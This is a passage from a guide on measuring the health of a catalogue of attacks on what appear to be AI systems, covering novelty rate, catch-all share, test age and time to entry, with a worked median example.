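| Novelty rate | New attacks that fit no category in force at the start of the quarter, divided by all new attacks filed | Vague categories lower it |
| Catch-all share | Attacks in categories that hold ten or more distinct techniques, divided by all attacks filed | A large category may be perfectly coherent |
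| Age of last test | Median number of days since the last test of each active entry | A recent test may have used an old version of the system |
| Time to first entry | Median number of days from an attack's first known appearance to its entry | Leaving out attacks that still have no entry lowers it |

The novelty rate and the catch-all share are best read together. If the novelty rate stays at 5% while the catch-all share rises from 20% to 35%, reviewers are probably stretching old categories to fit new attacks. To check, the maintainer can draw pairs of attacks from each large category and ask whether the same defence would stop both. If the answer is often no, the category may need splitting.

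The maintainer should report the median age of the last test together with the share of entries that nobody has tested on the current version. A median of 30 days is of little use if the developer released a new model last week, because at least half of the last tests were on an older version.

Time to first entry needs the most care, because leaving out attacks that are still waiting for an entry makes the catalogue look faster than it is. Suppose ten attacks appear in a quarter. Six get entries after 5, 8, 10, 12, 20 and 30 days, and four still have none after 60 days. The median is 11 days for the six with entries, but 25 days for all ten. The maintainer should also measure the time to a private entry separately from the time to a public one, because an embargo delays only the public entry.

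These figures should be reported alongside the rate at which reviewers agree at each level of the taxonomy and the number of reports still waiting to be processed. Without the number of waiting reports, readers could mistake a backlog like the National Vulnerability Database's for a fall in new attacks.
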